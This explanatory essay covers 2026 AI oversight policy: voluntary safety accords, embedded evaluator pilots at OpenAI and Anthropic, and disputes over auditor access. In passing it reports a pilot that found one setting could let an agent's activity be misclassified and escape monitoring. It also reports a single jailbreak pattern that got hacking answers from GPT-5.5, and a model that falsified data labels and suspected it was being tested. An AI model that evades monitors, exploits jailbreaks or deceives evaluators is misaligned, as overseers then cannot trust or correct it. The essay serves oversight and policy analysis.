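On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do. By 31 December, each company has to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

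A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on December 31, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there are no penalties for missing a date. The December commitments also don't specify what the auditor may see. One company could hire a firm to read its policies while another gave a team access to unreleased models, and both would have an external auditor. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. A binding version would need to specify access, or companies could comply with a very shallow audit.

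### A refusal in Britain

Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced models. It also came amid concern about how little the Trump administration had disclosed about its framework for AI security.

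Anthropic faced criticism but no legal consequences, because companies work with these institutes voluntarily. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's arrangements with the two bodies as voluntary agreements.

Such a refusal can deprive the public of useful information. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when the British institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that got hacking-related answers to all the harmful requests OpenAI had supplied. The testers worked from outside the company, but an ordinary customer who tried the same thing might have lost their account.

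### The case for working inside the company

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised embedded assessments in September 2026. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research group GovAI, argue that these assessments are the best way to examine how developers use AI internally, for example to write code and run experiments. The danger from internal use depends on what permissions the company gives its AI agents and how well it watches them, so testing the model through an API reveals only part of the danger.

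The best evidence for giving auditors more than query access is a pilot from March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal agents, and found that changing a single setting could cause an agent's activity to be misclassified, making it much less likely to be monitored. Querying Claude from outside would not have revealed this, and METR thought it would be very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

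Charnock and colleagues also expect on-site work to be safer for the company. A remote evaluator needs login details that attackers could steal, whereas an on-site evaluator can use the company's own devices in a secure room. An evaluator who already knows the systems could also start investigating an incident sooner.

Limited outside tests can leave an evaluator unable to conclude much. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra. The model falsified data labels in only 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41–51% of samples it stated that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. An embedded evaluator could compare such results with records of the model's work for OpenAI's staff. The model might suspect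 a test during ordinary work too, but the evaluator would no longer depend on test results alone.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. That seems right, although Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to be an embedded evaluator itself.

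Charnock and colleagues want assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company should give evaluators any further information they request or explain its specific reason for refusing. Serious concerns should go to the company's board and, if the board doesn't address them, to the government.

### Whether insiders stay independent

People who work inside a company for months, and need its consent to come back, may become reluctant to criticise it. They get to know the staff and start to share their assumptions, and they may hope for a job there.

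Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. But those inspectors usually have legal authority. An American slaughterhouse can't operate without federal inspection, and a bank can't dismiss its examiners over an unfavourable report. These precedents are therefore a better argument for a legal right to embed evaluators than for a voluntary programme. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem: voluntary assessments expose participating companies to legal and reputational risks that other companies avoid. However, one safeguard they mention for companies is an exit clause, which could let a company withdraw before the findings come out and keep its worst results private.

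Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators may join a competitor of the company they evaluated, to protect that company's secrets. They cite the American rule that certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. That rule has a different purpose, which is to protect the examiner's independence. An embedded evaluator should probably face both restrictions.

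Letting a company veto individual evaluators does limited damage if the company can't also choose the organisation they work for. Charnock and colleagues note that states must consent to individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets. The companies here, however, can also choose the organisation.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, set out its own conditions on 18 September in a letter whose signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the Forum called for evaluators to have the same access as the company's internal assessors, a direct line to the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. It also called for each company to admit evaluators with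 different specialities and points of view, which would make it harder for the company to rely on one friendly team.

OpenAI published its own list four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the list named four areas and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication. A delay for repairs is reasonable, but the company under assessment was helping to decide what assessors should examine.

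### What OpenAI's pilots allow

Altman had promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations. Their terms differ a good deal:

| Organisation | What it examines | What the published terms give it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, stages and records of training, monitoring systems, some staff |
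| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Models from that run, records of training and tests, monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities within the run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw reasoning; selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Analysis of model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

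All four get much more than query access, but Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the pilot's limits. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce can take disagreements to an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full findings. Transluce states that the arrangement is not comparable to "employee-like" access. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

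Critics objected within days. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Few employees would report a serious problem under those conditions. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

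Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak is in dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support him on the central point because they require permission to talk to employees, which an ordinary employee doesn't need.

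### Apollo's complaint

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was limiting the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the reply from Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, who called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and was disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks.

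The two statements may be partly compatible. Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI planned to give more access later, while Meinke understood the limit to apply to the whole assessment. But in the quoted reply, Chen doesn't say what access Apollo would get. In its November announcement, OpenAI had promised access to selected "models and training checkpoints", in the plural, for the first stage alone. If Meinke is right about the offer, it is narrower than what OpenAI announced.

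The narrower scope would leave most of Apollo's questions open. Apollo had agreed to assess four claims:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
2. Demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Part of one model's training could provide some evidence on the first claim, but hardly any on the third. Nightingale reached a similar conclusion in a memo, calling the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had earlier said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

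OpenAI and Apollo were still negotiating when the complaint became public. Apollo could speak openly because OpenAI had agreed to let it explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential. The agreement therefore protected Apollo's right to describe its access better than it protected the access itself. A legal right would let an evaluator ask a regulator or a court to decide what the provider owes it, whereas Apollo could only complain and risk losing future invitations.

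Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which covers six METR employees, appears closer to employee-like access. However, it involves only one company and one evaluator, which Anthropic chose.

### A few insiders or many outsiders

Far more people can query a public model than could work inside its developer. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations are qualified to do embedded assessments, and that those that are may have to take staff away from testing models before release. If embedded work replaced outside tests, the public could lose the evaluators who depend least on the companies.

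Having more auditors can partly make up for shallow access. Suppose 50 teams query a chatbot, and each has a 5% chance of noticing a particular fault. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. In practice the figure would be lower, because teams tend to copy each other's methods. If the fault doesn't show in the model's answers, as with the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring, the chance is zero however many teams try.

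Outsiders also cover subjects that the embedded assessments leave out. OpenAI's four pilots concern models that deceive, misbehave or escape monitoring, and none examines whether a model treats job applicants equally. Gao and colleagues could test that without an invitation, because they needed only paid accounts.

But no arrangement in the table gives outsiders like them a secure right to those accounts. The Commission has a legal power to query models, but outsiders cannot invoke it. The EU's code comes closest, but it covers only the most capable models of companies that have signed, and the provider decides whom to accept. The American laws give access, if at all, to auditors the developer hires. Most outsiders can query models because companies want to sell access, and a provider can change its terms or close an account without breaking any of these rules.

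Auditors have less access to products that companies don't sell to the public. To test a hiring tool with 2,000 pairs of invented applicants, an independent group would need consent from the vendor or an employer that uses the tool. If both refused, the group could submit the applications to employers one at a time, or hope that a rejected applicant sued and persuaded a court to order a test.
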